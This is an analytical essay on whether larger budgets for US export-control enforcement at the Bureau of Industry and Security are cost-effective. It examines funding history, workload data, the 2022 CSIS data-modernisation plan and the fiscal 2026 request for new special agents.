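# Cost-effectiveness arguments for larger US export enforcement budgets

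## What export enforcement does, what it costs and how its budget is set

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and enforces the rules on them. Its remit includes radars, some firearms and the advanced chips that power AI systems, while the State Department controls most weapons under a separate system. The United States has relied on the BIS rules much more since 2022. It tightened them against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and on October 7, 2022, it cut off sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

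The agency that enforces these controls is small. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2024, which began on October 1, 2023, and $235 million for fiscal 2026. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Since 2022, think tanks, officials and members of Congress have argued that extra money for enforcement buys an unusual amount of security for the sum spent, or even pays for itself. Judging that claim requires knowing what the agency's staff do, how many there are and who sets its budget.

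### From a lead to a penalty

An exporter needs a licence when the item, the destination, the buyer or the intended use falls under a control. BIS also keeps lists of foreign parties that face extra restrictions. The best known is the Entity List, which names parties that officials believe are acting against US security or foreign policy. Some rules cover products made abroad with American technology, so BIS can have jurisdiction over a chip that never enters the United States. Enforcement tries to stop diversion, which is moving a controlled item to a buyer or country it was not permitted to reach. The usual method is to sell the item to a firm in a third country, which ships it onward.

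A case typically starts with a lead, which may come from intelligence, a partner agency or a company that noticed something odd about an order. BIS analysts develop the better leads into packages for the special agents, who are criminal investigators with law enforcement powers.

Many leads come from end-use checks or prompt them. In these checks, an official visits a foreign buyer, before BIS grants a licence or after the goods have shipped, to find out whether the firm is genuine, whether it received the goods and whether it still has them. The fullest public account of the checks is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff. Export control officers, who are BIS enforcement officials stationed abroad, do most of the checks. In 2024 there were 11 of them in nine countries.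 Where no officer covers a country, BIS flies in a team of two agents, who complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. It makes such a trip to any one country only every two or three years.

In about a quarter of checks, BIS either finds a violation or a false statement, or cannot establish what happened, sometimes because it cannot find the company. When it finds a violation, BIS puts the buyer on an internal watch list and may refuse the licence or add the buyer to a public list. Agents from the nearest US field office also visit the exporter to find out what it knew.

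Coverage is thin. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made 1,304 checks worldwide on suspected diversion to Russia. Five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia, although four big American chipmakers exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021.

If suspect goods have not yet left the country, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can detain the shipment while it investigates, or seize it. Its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* report more than 700 detentions in the last full fiscal year, of goods worth over $313 million in total, and more than 2,600 seizures.

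Once goods have left the country, enforcement consists of investigation and punishment. Agents can subpoena records, execute warrants, make arrests and, under a 2018 law, run undercover operations. BIS can impose an administrative penalty, a civil fine that needs no court. The 2018 law set the maximum at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS does not have to prove that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, though knowledge tends to raise the fine. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. Criminal cases go through the Justice Department, which can seek prison sentences as well as fines. In that fiscal year, civil penalties came to a little over $6.5 million and criminal fines to just under $5 million.

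Value for money is harder to calculate because BIS shares enforcement work with other agencies. FBI and Homeland Security agents also investigate export cases, and federal prosecutors bring them to court, all on other budgets. Dividing the results of a joint case by BIS's spending alone leaves out part of the cost.

### The parts of the agency

Export Enforcement, which does the work described above, had $86.0 million and 247 positions in fiscal 2024. That is 45% of the agency's $191.0 million and 42% of its 585 positions. Export Administration, which reviews licence applications and writes the rules, had $74.2 million and 218 positions.

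The remaining $30.9 million and 120 positions were under "management and policy coordination", but most of those people work for an office that Congress funded to look for foreign threats in the communications and software supply chain inside the United States. It has, for example, restricted Chinese and Russian components in internet-connected cars. The office does not catch chip smugglers, but its funding is included in every headline figure for BIS.

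At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 funded positions were vacant, including 19 in Export Enforcement. These figures are from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

### How Congress arrives at a figure

The president first submits a budget request. The House and Senate appropriations committees then each write a bill, the two chambers negotiate a compromise, and the president signs it. The amount can change at every step. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $303 million for BIS. The House committee's bill offered the full amount, a 59% increase, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The law enacted in January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, provided $235 million. BIS received $44 million of the $112 million increase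 it sought.

When Congress misses the October 1 deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies funded at about the previous year's level. In fiscal 2025 the stopgap lasted the whole year. The administration had requested $223 million for BIS, but its budget stayed at $191 million, where it had been since fiscal 2023. By then, two years of inflation had reduced the purchasing power of that sum by about 5%.

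BIS officials told GAO that they often cut their staffing requests substantially because of legal limits on federal spending. The requests are therefore a poor guide to what the agency thinks it needs, and even less reliable as a guide to what it actually needs.

BIS also competes for money with much larger agencies. Congress funds it through a bill that covers the Commerce and Justice departments, the FBI, NASA and the National Science Foundation, and appropriators must keep the bill's total spending under a ceiling called its allocation. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) puts the fiscal 2026 total at $82.6 billion, including $24.4 billion for NASA and $10.6 billion for the FBI. BIS received less than 0.3% of the total.

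Doubling so small a budget would barely change the bill's total. But under a fixed ceiling, every extra dollar for BIS has to come from another agency in the bill, and NASA and the FBI have much more support in Congress than an export licensing office does. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the job of dividing the money as balancing law enforcement, national security, economic development, science and space with limited resources. BIS therefore has to show that its work is worth the money and also make it look like a better use of that money than a space probe or a squad of FBI agents.

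Congress can get around the statutory spending caps, for example by labelling money as emergency spending, which is exempt. It did this with $20 million of BIS's $191 million in the fiscal 2024 law.

### Has the budget been flat since 2010?

The most common argument for more money is that BIS has had no real increase for over a decade. The Senate subcommittee makes a more careful claim, that funding for "core export control functions" has been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. *Spreadsheets vs Smugglers*, a think tank essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise limits the claim to "core activities". This qualifier is often dropped. *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia from accessing advanced computer chips* (Madhani and Boak, 2024), an Associated Press story on the subcommittee's findings, applies the claim to the whole $191 million budget and quotes a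 Commerce Department spokesman who said the budget had been "stagnant for a decade".

GAO found that BIS's appropriation grew by 104% from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2024, or by 52% after inflation, so the claim is wrong for the whole budget.

GAO's starting year, 2013, makes the growth look larger, though, because automatic spending cuts hit the entire government that year. According to FreightWaves' *Sequester cuts hamper outreach on export reform*, they took about $7 million from BIS and left it with just under $94 million. GAO notes a cancellation of $8.2 million in its 2013 figure. Adding that back lowers the real growth to about 39%.

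Starting from 2010 has the opposite effect, because the budget rose sharply that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2011 Budget in Brief* shows it rising from $83.7 million in fiscal 2009 to $100.3 million in fiscal 2010. The increase included $10 million for a new programme against cyber espionage, as Nextgov's *Commerce Department gets funds to combat cyber espionage* (2009) reported. Adjusted with the consumer price index in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index 1800*, the budget grew 56% in real terms from fiscal 2009 to fiscal 2024, and 32% from fiscal 2010. Moving the base by one year changes the measured growth by more than 20 percentage points, but the budget was not flat from either year.

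The measured change in the budget depends even more on which parts of the agency are counted than on the starting year. The table compares the agency's parts in fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2024, in millions of dollars.

| Part of BIS | 2010 | 2010 in 2024 prices | 2024 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | 39.9 | 57.3 | 86.0 | +50% |
| Export Administration | 54.4 | 78.3 | 74.2 | −5% |
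| Management and policy coordination | 6.1 | 8.7 | 30.9 | +254% |
| Total | 100.3 | 144.3 | 191.0 | +32% |

The licensing budget has stayed flat since 2010, while the enforcement budget has grown by half. BIS may have allocated overhead across these lines differently in the two years, so the split is less precise than the totals, but the difference in growth is still clear.

GAO counted 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024. Of the 182 added positions, 104 (57%) went to the communications supply-chain office. Export Enforcement grew 44%, from 171 positions to 247, while Export Administration went from 217 to 218.

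The subcommittee's description of funding for BIS's core functions as "essentially flat" relies on a letter from BIS that stays in the subcommittee's files, so outsiders cannot see which functions BIS called core. The obvious candidate for exclusion is the supply-chain office, which BIS set up with $26 million of its fiscal 2023 increase. Without that sum, the fiscal 2024 budget is still about 14% above the 2010 level in real terms, which is better described as slow growth over fourteen years than as "essentially flat".

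People probably still repeat the claim because it was true when they learned it. In fiscal 2017 BIS had $112.5 million, almost exactly its 2010 budget adjusted for inflation, and in fiscal 2021 its budget was still only about 7% above the 2010 level in real terms. BIS then received $22 million in emergency money for the response to the war in Ukraine and a $50 million increase for fiscal 2023. GAO found that fiscal 2022 and 2023 account for 60% of the growth since 2013.

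### How fast the work has grown

A budget can grow and still fall behind. GAO compiled BIS's own workload measures for fiscal 2013 and 2023, and these are the ones that bear most on the argument:

| Activity | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Requests to classify items | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
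| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Preventive enforcement actions and cases with charges | 1,403 | 1,846 | +32% |

Export Administration handled 50% more applications with almost the same number of positions. Its staff have good reason to complain about their workload, even after accounting for the fall in classification requests. In Export Enforcement, end-use checks and positions rose at nearly the same rate, and the number of actions and cases rose somewhat more slowly.

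That does not show that enforcement is keeping up with diversion. A count of end-use checks measures only what officers did, and with 11 officers abroad the total could hardly have been much higher. Nobody has measured how much diversion there is to find, but it may have grown faster than the number of checks. BIS told the Senate subcommittee that exports subject to its licence requirements had risen about 126% since 2014, and the Armenian figures also suggest faster growth.

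Other comparisons are weaker than they look. The subcommittee compared a flat, inflation-adjusted budget with a 58% rise in US goods exports between 2010 and 2023, but the export figures are in current dollars. Adjusted by the same consumer price index, exports rose about 13%.

GAO itself cautioned that the workload measures leave out how long each task takes and how many people it needs. A licence for an AI chip cluster in a country known for transshipment may take many times the work of a routine renewal. BIS has not produced figures for time and staffing per task, and without them the growth in workload does not show how large the budget should be. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

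### Three meanings of "cost-effective"

People who call export enforcement a bargain make at least three different claims, and evidence for one often provides little support for the others.

Some argue that BIS could get more work out of each dollar. The think tank CSIS made this case in *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022), a report on the agency's outdated data systems. CSIS held that "relatively modest investments" could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive, as quoted in Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* (2022). This is the easiest claim to test, at least in principle, because one can count what analysts get done before and after. But searches, leads and checks are only steps toward stopping a shipment. An analyst who finds ten times as many suspicious buyers achieves little if no agents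 are available to follow up.

Others mean that enforcement brings in more money than it costs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). But the money enforcement brings in may not reflect how well the controls achieve their purpose. Fines are collected after the goods have gone. If the threat of punishment deterred every violation, there would be no fines, and the agency would look like a pure loss by this measure. A unit that had to cover its costs through fines would also have reason to pursue large American companies that can pay and neglect front companies in Hong Kong that never will.

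The third claim is that the harm prevented is worth more than the money spent. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* compares a budget of just under $200 million with the aim of the policy, which is to shape the balance of military power, and with the scale of smuggling, which includes at least eight Chinese chip-smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. The Senate subcommittee similarly observed that BIS costs less than two fighter jets. These comparisons show that the agency is cheap and the stakes are high, but they don't show the marginal return, such as how much diversion another $10 million would prevent. The average return on the budget could be excellent and the marginal return poor if existing agents already take the best cases. The reverse could be true if the agency has too few people to pursue good leads.

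## The 2022 proposal to modernise the agency's data systems

In December 2022, two months after the United States restricted chip sales to China, the Center for Strategic and International Studies published a plan by Gregory Allen, Emily Benson and William Reinsch to make BIS's analysts more productive. They had interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former officials, executives at companies that BIS regulates, and technology experts. They found that BIS analysts did most of their work with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, which they blamed on decades of underinvestment. They proposed an extra $44.6 million a year, which they thought was probably one of the best investments available in US national security.

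### What the analysts had to work with

BIS relies on a government database of trade transactions that holds tens of billions of records. Several people told CSIS that parts of it failed so often that an analyst could run the same search twice in a row and get different results. Commerce's own data also cover only direct exports from the United States. They can show a shipment of chips reaching a distributor in a third country, but not any later shipment from there, which is when diversion usually happens.

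Officials at other agencies, including intelligence agencies, said it was hard to exchange vital information with BIS because its tools were outdated. CSIS thought BIS was even further behind in using open-source data, meaning company registries, shipping records and other information that anyone can look up or buy. Government officials asked CSIS not to publish details of the sources BIS used or lacked, because smuggling networks change their behaviour when they learn BIS's methods. The request was reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check how far behind BIS was.

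Former officials told CSIS that the Russian and Chinese militaries can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while BIS may need years to expose one, if it ever does. Once an analyst suspects a company, assembling the evidence to put it on the Entity List takes weeks or months. The analyst has to document the company's ties to a foreign military or intelligence service, its technology and its licensing history, and work out whether the company could buy a substitute elsewhere. By the time BIS lists the company, its owners may have created another. One former official said that thousands of firms met the criteria for listing but had not been listed because nobody had the resources to do the analysis.

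### From a shared phone number to a visit

CSIS illustrated its plan with a company in Eastern Europe that claims to make tractors but shares a phone number with a firm that supplies engines to the Russian military. If the company orders American electronics, an analyst with a search engine may find a plausible website and a valid registration, neither of which mentions the engine supplier. To find the connection, the analyst has to think of searching for the phone number and look wherever the supplier's number appears, which may be in a procurement notice in Russian.

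The system CSIS proposed would find the match even if nobody thought to look for it. BIS would buy or collect records in bulk, such as shareholder registries, customs data, court filings and procurement notices. Software would then convert them to a common format and join them to the government's own data, including licence applications, export filings and intelligence. The result would be a knowledge graph, a database that stores companies, people, addresses and phone numbers as points and the relationships between them as links. In it, the tractor company and the engine supplier would both be linked to the same phone number.

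The software would then carry out entity resolution, working out whether different records refer to the same company or person, or to related ones. It compares owners, addresses, phone numbers and email accounts, allowing for misspellings, transposed dates of birth and names in different languages. When it finds a suspicious match, it alerts an analyst. CSIS noted that the firms selling such tools generally leave the judgement to the government, so the analyst opens the underlying records and decides whether the match is significant. The system has to keep a trail from each alert to those records, because BIS may have to defend its decision in court.

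If the match is confirmed, BIS can refuse a licence, start the process of listing the company, or send an agent or export control officer to the address to check whether anyone makes tractors there.

Human review is essential because many matches are innocent. An accountant or company-formation agent may register dozens of unrelated firms under one phone number. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 foreign buyers are fronts, and that the software flags 90 of the fronts along with 1% of the honest buyers. Of its 1,089 alerts, 999 would be false. Whenever fronts are rare, even accurate software will produce mostly false alarms. Analysts could dismiss many of them from their desks, but the rest would need a visit, and BIS made only 1,509 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2023.

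### Why better analysis needs more agents

CSIS anticipated this problem. Even with poor tools, the analysts were already identifying more companies to inspect than BIS had staff for. One interviewee thought that 500 criminal investigators inside the United States would still have more than enough to do. In mid-2025 BIS had about 150 investigators, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025).

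Better data could help even if BIS hired no more agents. Agents with no spare time can still benefit from extra leads, because they can drop weak ones in favour of strong ones. Other responses don't need an agent. CSIS pointed out that companies do most of the work of export control themselves, largely by checking their customers against the government's lists. Adding one front company to a list can stop sales by every exporter that checks it.

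CSIS nevertheless included 48 enforcement positions in its plan. It did not explain how it chose that number, which is about a fifth of the 247 positions Export Enforcement had in fiscal 2024. If analysts produced five or ten times as many leads, a fifth more staff could follow up only a small part of the increase. Most of the benefit would have to come from choosing better cases and making listings faster.

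### The price

The plan would give BIS $25 million a year for five years to buy data, combine it in a modern platform, hire specialists such as data scientists and train staff. It would also fund the 48 enforcement positions at $18.4 million a year, or about $383,000 each. Another $1.2 million would pay for secure rooms where the new staff could handle classified material.

The total of $44.6 million is small by the standards of national security spending, but it was nearly a third of BIS's regular budget of $141 million for fiscal 2022. It may also be too low, because CSIS was inconsistent about what the $25 million a year would cover. In one passage it excluded the cost of building the system, while elsewhere it included construction, maintenance and staffing. If construction is extra, a large government software project like this could cost a good deal more.

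CSIS said it based the $25 million estimate on comparable projects at other agencies, but it didn't name any of them or give their costs or results. It mentioned the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and the Treasury, along with the intelligence agencies, only to say that they were further ahead in using open-source data. The estimate came from conversations with officials and private technology providers, including people who build such systems for the government. Those people know what the work costs, but they may also hope to sell it. Accrete AI, one of the report's two funders, is an AI software company.

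### Would analysts become 5 to 10 times as productive?

CSIS gave no calculation for this claim. The closest it came to supporting it was one interviewee's remark that enforcement officers spend 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. CSIS suggested that new technology could reverse these proportions, which would quadruple the time available for analysis. If searching took no time at all, analysis time would increase fivefold, so faster searching alone could reach only the bottom of the CSIS range. For a tenfold gain, the software would also have to make the analysis twice as fast.

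The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later published figures that allow a slightly more realistic estimate. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request*, BIS put the average time for a typical search on companies of interest at 59 hours and predicted that better data tools would cut this to about 2 hours. If search time fell in the same proportion for a case that requires 80 hours of searching and 20 hours of analysis, the searching would take 2.7 hours and the analysis would still take 20. An analyst could then complete about 4.4 times as many such cases.

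That is close to the lower CSIS figure, and it would be an excellent return on $25 million a year. But the estimate combines one person's impression with a prediction that BIS published without giving a method. It is also unclear whether the 59 hours are all work or include time spent waiting for results. If they include waiting, the gain would be smaller, because analysts can do other work while they wait.

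The promised gain is a judgement by people who knew the agency and its tools, and nobody had measured it. BIS could have tested it without much difficulty by giving new tools to some of its analysts for six months and comparing their leads with those of the others. It also has a rough measure of quality in the share of end-use checks that uncover a problem or fail to establish what happened. That share is about a quarter, and it should rise if better software picks better targets.

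### Is it one of the best returns in national security?

CSIS supported its claim about return on investment by comparing the cost with US military aid to Ukraine, which had reached $18.3 billion since the February 2022 invasion. It asked how many Russian weapons would never have reached the battlefield if the United States had spent a tiny fraction of that sum on BIS between 2014 and 2022.

Eight years of the proposed funding would have cost about $357 million, or 2% of the aid. By that reckoning, the plan would have paid for itself if it had reduced Ukraine's need for American weapons by 2%. This threshold is low enough to make the argument attractive even to someone who doubts the productivity figures.

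CSIS did not try to show that the plan would have met this threshold, though, and some of its evidence suggests that doing so would have been hard. It cited a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons systems. At least 80 were subject to US export controls. If the true number was close to 80, BIS's controls did not cover most of the kinds found. CSIS also acknowledged that Russia had probably acquired most of the American microelectronics in these weapons before the United States tightened its controls in 2014. Better databases would have done little to stop Russia from acquiring either group of components.

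The case is stronger for the years after 2022, when the controls covered far more goods and Russia had to replace what it was losing in the war. But smugglers adapt, and CSIS quoted an interviewee who expected Russian networks to become more sophisticated as BIS caught the easy cases. CSIS also did not compare the plan with other opportunities in national security, so its analysis cannot establish that the plan is one of the best. It does show that even a small effect would justify the cost.

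### What happened to the money

Nextgov reported that Alan Estevez, who then led BIS, endorsed the call for funding at the launch event. He didn't expect staff to have much trouble learning the tools, and he thought BIS could buy some of them, such as automatic alerts about particular companies, as a service.

Congress added $50 million to BIS's budget for fiscal 2023, more than CSIS had asked for. But setting up a supply-chain office left BIS with $24 million for everything else, less than the combined cost of the CSIS plan's technology and the new agents.

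BIS requested $3.5 million in its fiscal 2025 budget to start replacing SNAP-R, through which exporters apply for licences, and IMS-R, which BIS uses to manage investigations. The two applications date from 2006 and 2008. BIS had moved both to the cloud and patched them repeatedly, but it reported that they could no longer handle the workload. Licence applications had risen from 14,966 in 2006 to 38,398 in 2023, an increase of 157%, which BIS misreported as over 250%. The money would have paid for assembling a team, finding out what users needed, beginning the design and organising the data.

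In the Heritage Foundation commentary *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, Dorsey (2025) puts the modernisation request at only $122,000. BIS had divided the project's funding among three parts of its budget, and this amount was the smallest of the three.

A separate request for $4 million was closer to CSIS's proposal. The money would have paid for combining commercial and intelligence data with BIS's records on licences, exports and enforcement. BIS planned more than 450 automatic triggers, including one that would alert analysts when shipments of AI chips to a possible transit country rose sharply. The money would also have supported existing data projects with the National Security Agency and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. One aim was to automatically screen every foreign party to a licence application against intelligence.

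BIS expected this project to cut search times from 59 hours to 2. If both figures refer to hours of work, the project would have been good value. At the CSIS cost per position, $4 million pays for about ten people. If each spent 2,000 hours a year only on searches, they could complete about 340 a year between them with the old tools. One analyst with the new tools could complete the same number in about four months.

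The two requests came to $7.5 million. In the same budget, however, BIS proposed cutting $5.25 million from its IT and telecommunications contracts to help absorb rising costs elsewhere. It warned that the cut would prevent it from fully moving to CUESS, its internal licensing system. The net increase would have been $2.25 million, about a tenth of the annual technology spending CSIS had proposed.

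BIS did not get even that, because the full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 added nothing for either project.

All of the increase that BIS requested for fiscal 2026 was for enforcement and for engineers to support it. Congress granted a smaller increase, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* describes as being for enforcement, with no sum set aside for systems. For fiscal 2027, *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by Kessler (2026), who now leads BIS, lists increases for enforcement, licensing engineers and investigations of imports, but again no sum for data systems. BIS plans to hire people to generate more leads. The request includes 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, an article by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

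The CSIS plan would have put $75 million into technology over fiscal 2025, 2026 and 2027. BIS identified $7.5 million in increases for that purpose, and Congress funded none of them as an increase. BIS also pays for technology out of its regular budget, so this shortfall covers only new money.

The enforcement half of the plan has fared much better. According to Kessler, Export Enforcement had 299 positions in fiscal 2026, 52 more than in fiscal 2024. CSIS had wanted to add 48. The government has funded these positions but not the data system that was supposed to help staff choose which leads to follow up.

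### What BIS has built

GAO found in its 2025 audit that BIS had made only incremental improvements to the licensing systems. Officials at the departments of Defense, Energy and State, who review licence applications alongside BIS, have to look for relevant information in several places.

| System | What it contains | Can other agencies use it? |
|---|---|---|
| CUESS | BIS's internal work on licence applications | Only at times, such as during long outages of USXPORTS |
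| USXPORTS | Applications sent to other agencies, and their recommendations | Yes |
| Classified SharePoint site | BIS reports on foreign parties since 2016 | On request, with approval |
| Classified email | Information for meetings on disputed applications | Yes |

The reports on the SharePoint site assess the risk that a foreign party will divert goods. BIS does not upload them to USXPORTS, so an Energy Department reviewer may not know a report exists. In the tractor example, BIS could have found and recorded the shared phone number, and another agency could still have recommended approving the licence without seeing it. Some reviewers told GAO they had recommended refusing an application just to start the formal dispute process, which would require BIS to share more information.

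Part of this problem looks much cheaper to solve than the one CSIS described. BIS told GAO that it could adjust CUESS to pass documents into USXPORTS, and that a shared portal for classified material would help. But the Defense Department runs USXPORTS and would have to make any changes to it, so a larger BIS budget alone would not be enough. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to give the other agencies easier access.

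Progress may also be slow because BIS has difficulty introducing new software. In January 2023 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended that BIS keep central records of its agents' firearms training. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, BIS said it was still integrating the software for this, blamed the delay on circumstances beyond its control, and hoped to finish by December 2025. A records system for fewer than 200 agents is far simpler to build than one that links billions of trade records in many languages. BIS can still build simpler tools, such as the online portal its supply-chain office opened in March 2025, where companies file declarations under the rules on connected cars.

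### The CSIS figure returns in a bill

Some members of Congress have tried to revive the proposal. Representative Jason Crow and two colleagues introduced the *Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2024, and Crow reintroduced it in 2025 with three co-sponsors. The 2025 bill would have BIS replace its main systems with a unified one and improve its ability to detect shell companies. It would authorise $25 million a year for four years, while CSIS proposed the same annual sum for five. The bill does not specify whether better systems would require more staff or fewer, but would have BIS consult Congress on the question.

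The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 39 votes to 5, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would spend $99 million by 2031 if they provided the full amount. The estimate shows no change in government revenue, so it does not include any additional fines from the new systems.

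In June 2026 Crow offered much the same text as an amendment to a larger bill, but with a different source of funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) would take the $25 million a year from money that Congress had already appropriated to BIS. That avoids a fight over new spending, but it would use more than a tenth of the agency's fiscal 2026 budget. At the CSIS price, the same sum would pay for about 65 enforcement positions. Without a trial of the tools, BIS would have little evidence for deciding whether the new systems were worth more than those positions.

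## The fiscal 2026 request for 193 new agents

In May 2025 the administration asked Congress to more than double Export Enforcement's budget, mostly to hire 193 special agents. BIS argued that its agents had two to four times as many cases as FBI agents doing similar work. BIS received about a third of the extra enforcement money it requested. The size of that increase depends on the baseline used, because the White House had withheld a tenth of BIS's budget two months before the request.

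### The missing $20 million

The stopgap law of March 15, 2025, gave BIS $191 million instead of the $223 million it had sought and kept the emergency label on $20 million of it.

Congress had used the label to get around the spending caps, and did not tie the $20 million to any particular emergency. But an agency can spend such money only if the president also accepts the label, and on March 24 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) accepted it for only some of the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) reports that OMB accepted $1.441 billion of the $2 billion in emergency money for the agencies that share a funding bill with BIS. The $20 million for BIS was part of the $559 million that OMB left out.

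Senators of both parties objected, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, its senior Democrat, challenged OMB's authority to accept only part of the money. They pointed out that the administration had never asked Congress to remove the money from the stopgap law, and complained that they had learned of the decision from the press. Six Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren of the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision illegal and reckless. They asked OMB to explain its legal justification and how the cut would affect BIS's work.

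Under the stopgap law, emergency money becomes available only if the president designates "all such amounts" as emergency spending. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, took this to mean that the president must accept all of the money or none of it. That seems the most natural reading, and DeLauro noted that OMB had followed it during Trump's first term. But it would not necessarily have helped BIS, because the president could still have rejected all of the money.

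It is unclear whether BIS ever got the money. In July 2025, with less than three months of the fiscal year left, Export Compliance Daily still counted it as cut. Official tables do not settle this, because the Congressional Research Service includes all the emergency money in its 2025 figures whether or not the White House accepted the emergency label. If OMB never released the $20 million, BIS had $171 million in new money that year, and every later increase was $20 million larger than the official comparison suggests. In its next request, BIS asked Congress to drop the label, which would have stopped OMB from withholding part of its budget this way again.

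### What BIS wanted to buy

In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested a $112 million increase, including $106 million for 226 new positions in Export Enforcement. The 193 new agents would work inside the United States. BIS also wanted 18 more export control officers, in addition to the 12 it already had in ten cities from Ottawa to Taipei. The other 15 positions were for all remaining Export Enforcement staff, including analysts, and BIS did not explain what those 15 people would do.

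The new positions would cost $469,000 each on average, while the 247 existing ones cost $348,000 each in fiscal 2024. CSIS had estimated $383,000 per enforcement position. BIS also expected to fill the positions gradually, so the new staff would do only 176 person-years of work in the first year, at about $602,000 per person-year. Some of the extra cost must come from setting up new agents and posting officers abroad, but BIS gave no breakdown, so it is hard to know how much of the $106 million would recur every year.

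The other $6 million would pay for 19 engineers and other technical staff in Export Administration. These staff determine whether an item needed a licence, which agents must know before they can get a warrant or file charges, and they also testify in court. BIS had 33 of them for about 150 agents, or one for every 4.5 agents, and said it needed at least 19 more to keep the ratio similar.

Adding 19 technical staff would not have kept the old ratio of technical staff to agents, which would have required about 42 more. With 52 technical staff and 343 agents, each technical staff member would have had to support 6.6 agents. If the new agents had produced more cases, some of those cases might have lost the time saved at the agent stage while waiting for an engineer.

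### Do BIS agents have too many cases?

BIS seems to have based the number 193 on workload, though it also argued that agents bring in more in fines than they cost. It reported that its field agents had 23 cases each on average. At the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the main investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, agents working on comparable export cases typically had 6 to 10. BIS said that the overload kept its agents from pursuing many potential violations, and that 193 more agents would lower the average to between 6 and 10.

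Adding 193 agents would only just bring caseloads into the range of 6 to 10 per agent. About 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 cases in total. If 343 agents shared those cases, each would have about 10. Getting down to 6 would take 575 agents. In the summary of the same request, BIS gave a different average of 26 cases and another 19 leads per agent, and did not explain the difference. At 26 cases each, the 150 agents would have 3,900 cases, and 343 agents would still have more than 11 each.

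The calculation also assumes that the total number of cases stays the same, but one reason to hire agents is to open cases that nobody has time for now. The current 150 agents have 19 leads waiting each, or 2,850 in total. If a third of those became cases, the total would rise from 3,450 to 4,400, and 343 agents would have about 13 each. BIS would miss its target, but the country might be better off than if the agents had met it by ignoring the leads.

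A caseload is also a poor measure of how much agents get done. When the backlog is stable, the number of open cases per agent equals the new cases an agent takes on each year times the average number of years a case stays open. An agent who takes on 46 cases a year and finishes each in six months will have 23 open at any time, and so will an agent who takes on 10 a year and needs 2.3 years for each. The first pattern would suggest a busy office with a lot of routine work, and the second a serious backlog. BIS did not tell Congress how many new cases there were or how long cases took.

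The results BIS reported do not resolve this. It brought nearly 70 administrative enforcement actions in the last full fiscal year, of which 42 were orders denying export privileges to people or companies already convicted of certain federal crimes. Seventy actions is a small number for an agency with about 3,450 open cases. The comparison is rough because the count excludes criminal prosecutions and an agent may rightly close a case with a warning or no action. But a low yield could mean that agents lack the time to finish good cases, or that many of the cases are weak. If they are weak, BIS could reduce the caseload by closing them, which would cost almost nothing.

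### Are the cases comparable?

BIS compared its agents with the right group, FBI and HSI agents who work on export-related cases. But it did not say where the range of 6 to 10 came from or whether the three agencies define a case the same way.

A BIS case and an FBI case may not involve the same amount of work. BIS can end a case with an administrative penalty, so some of its cases may need only a review of shipping records and a few letters, while an FBI agent is more likely to be building a criminal case that could go to trial. The agencies also work together. BIS had agents in 14 FBI offices, two HSI offices and two offices of the Defense Department's criminal investigators. If a BIS agent and an FBI agent pursue the same smuggler, both may count the case as their own although each does only part of the work.

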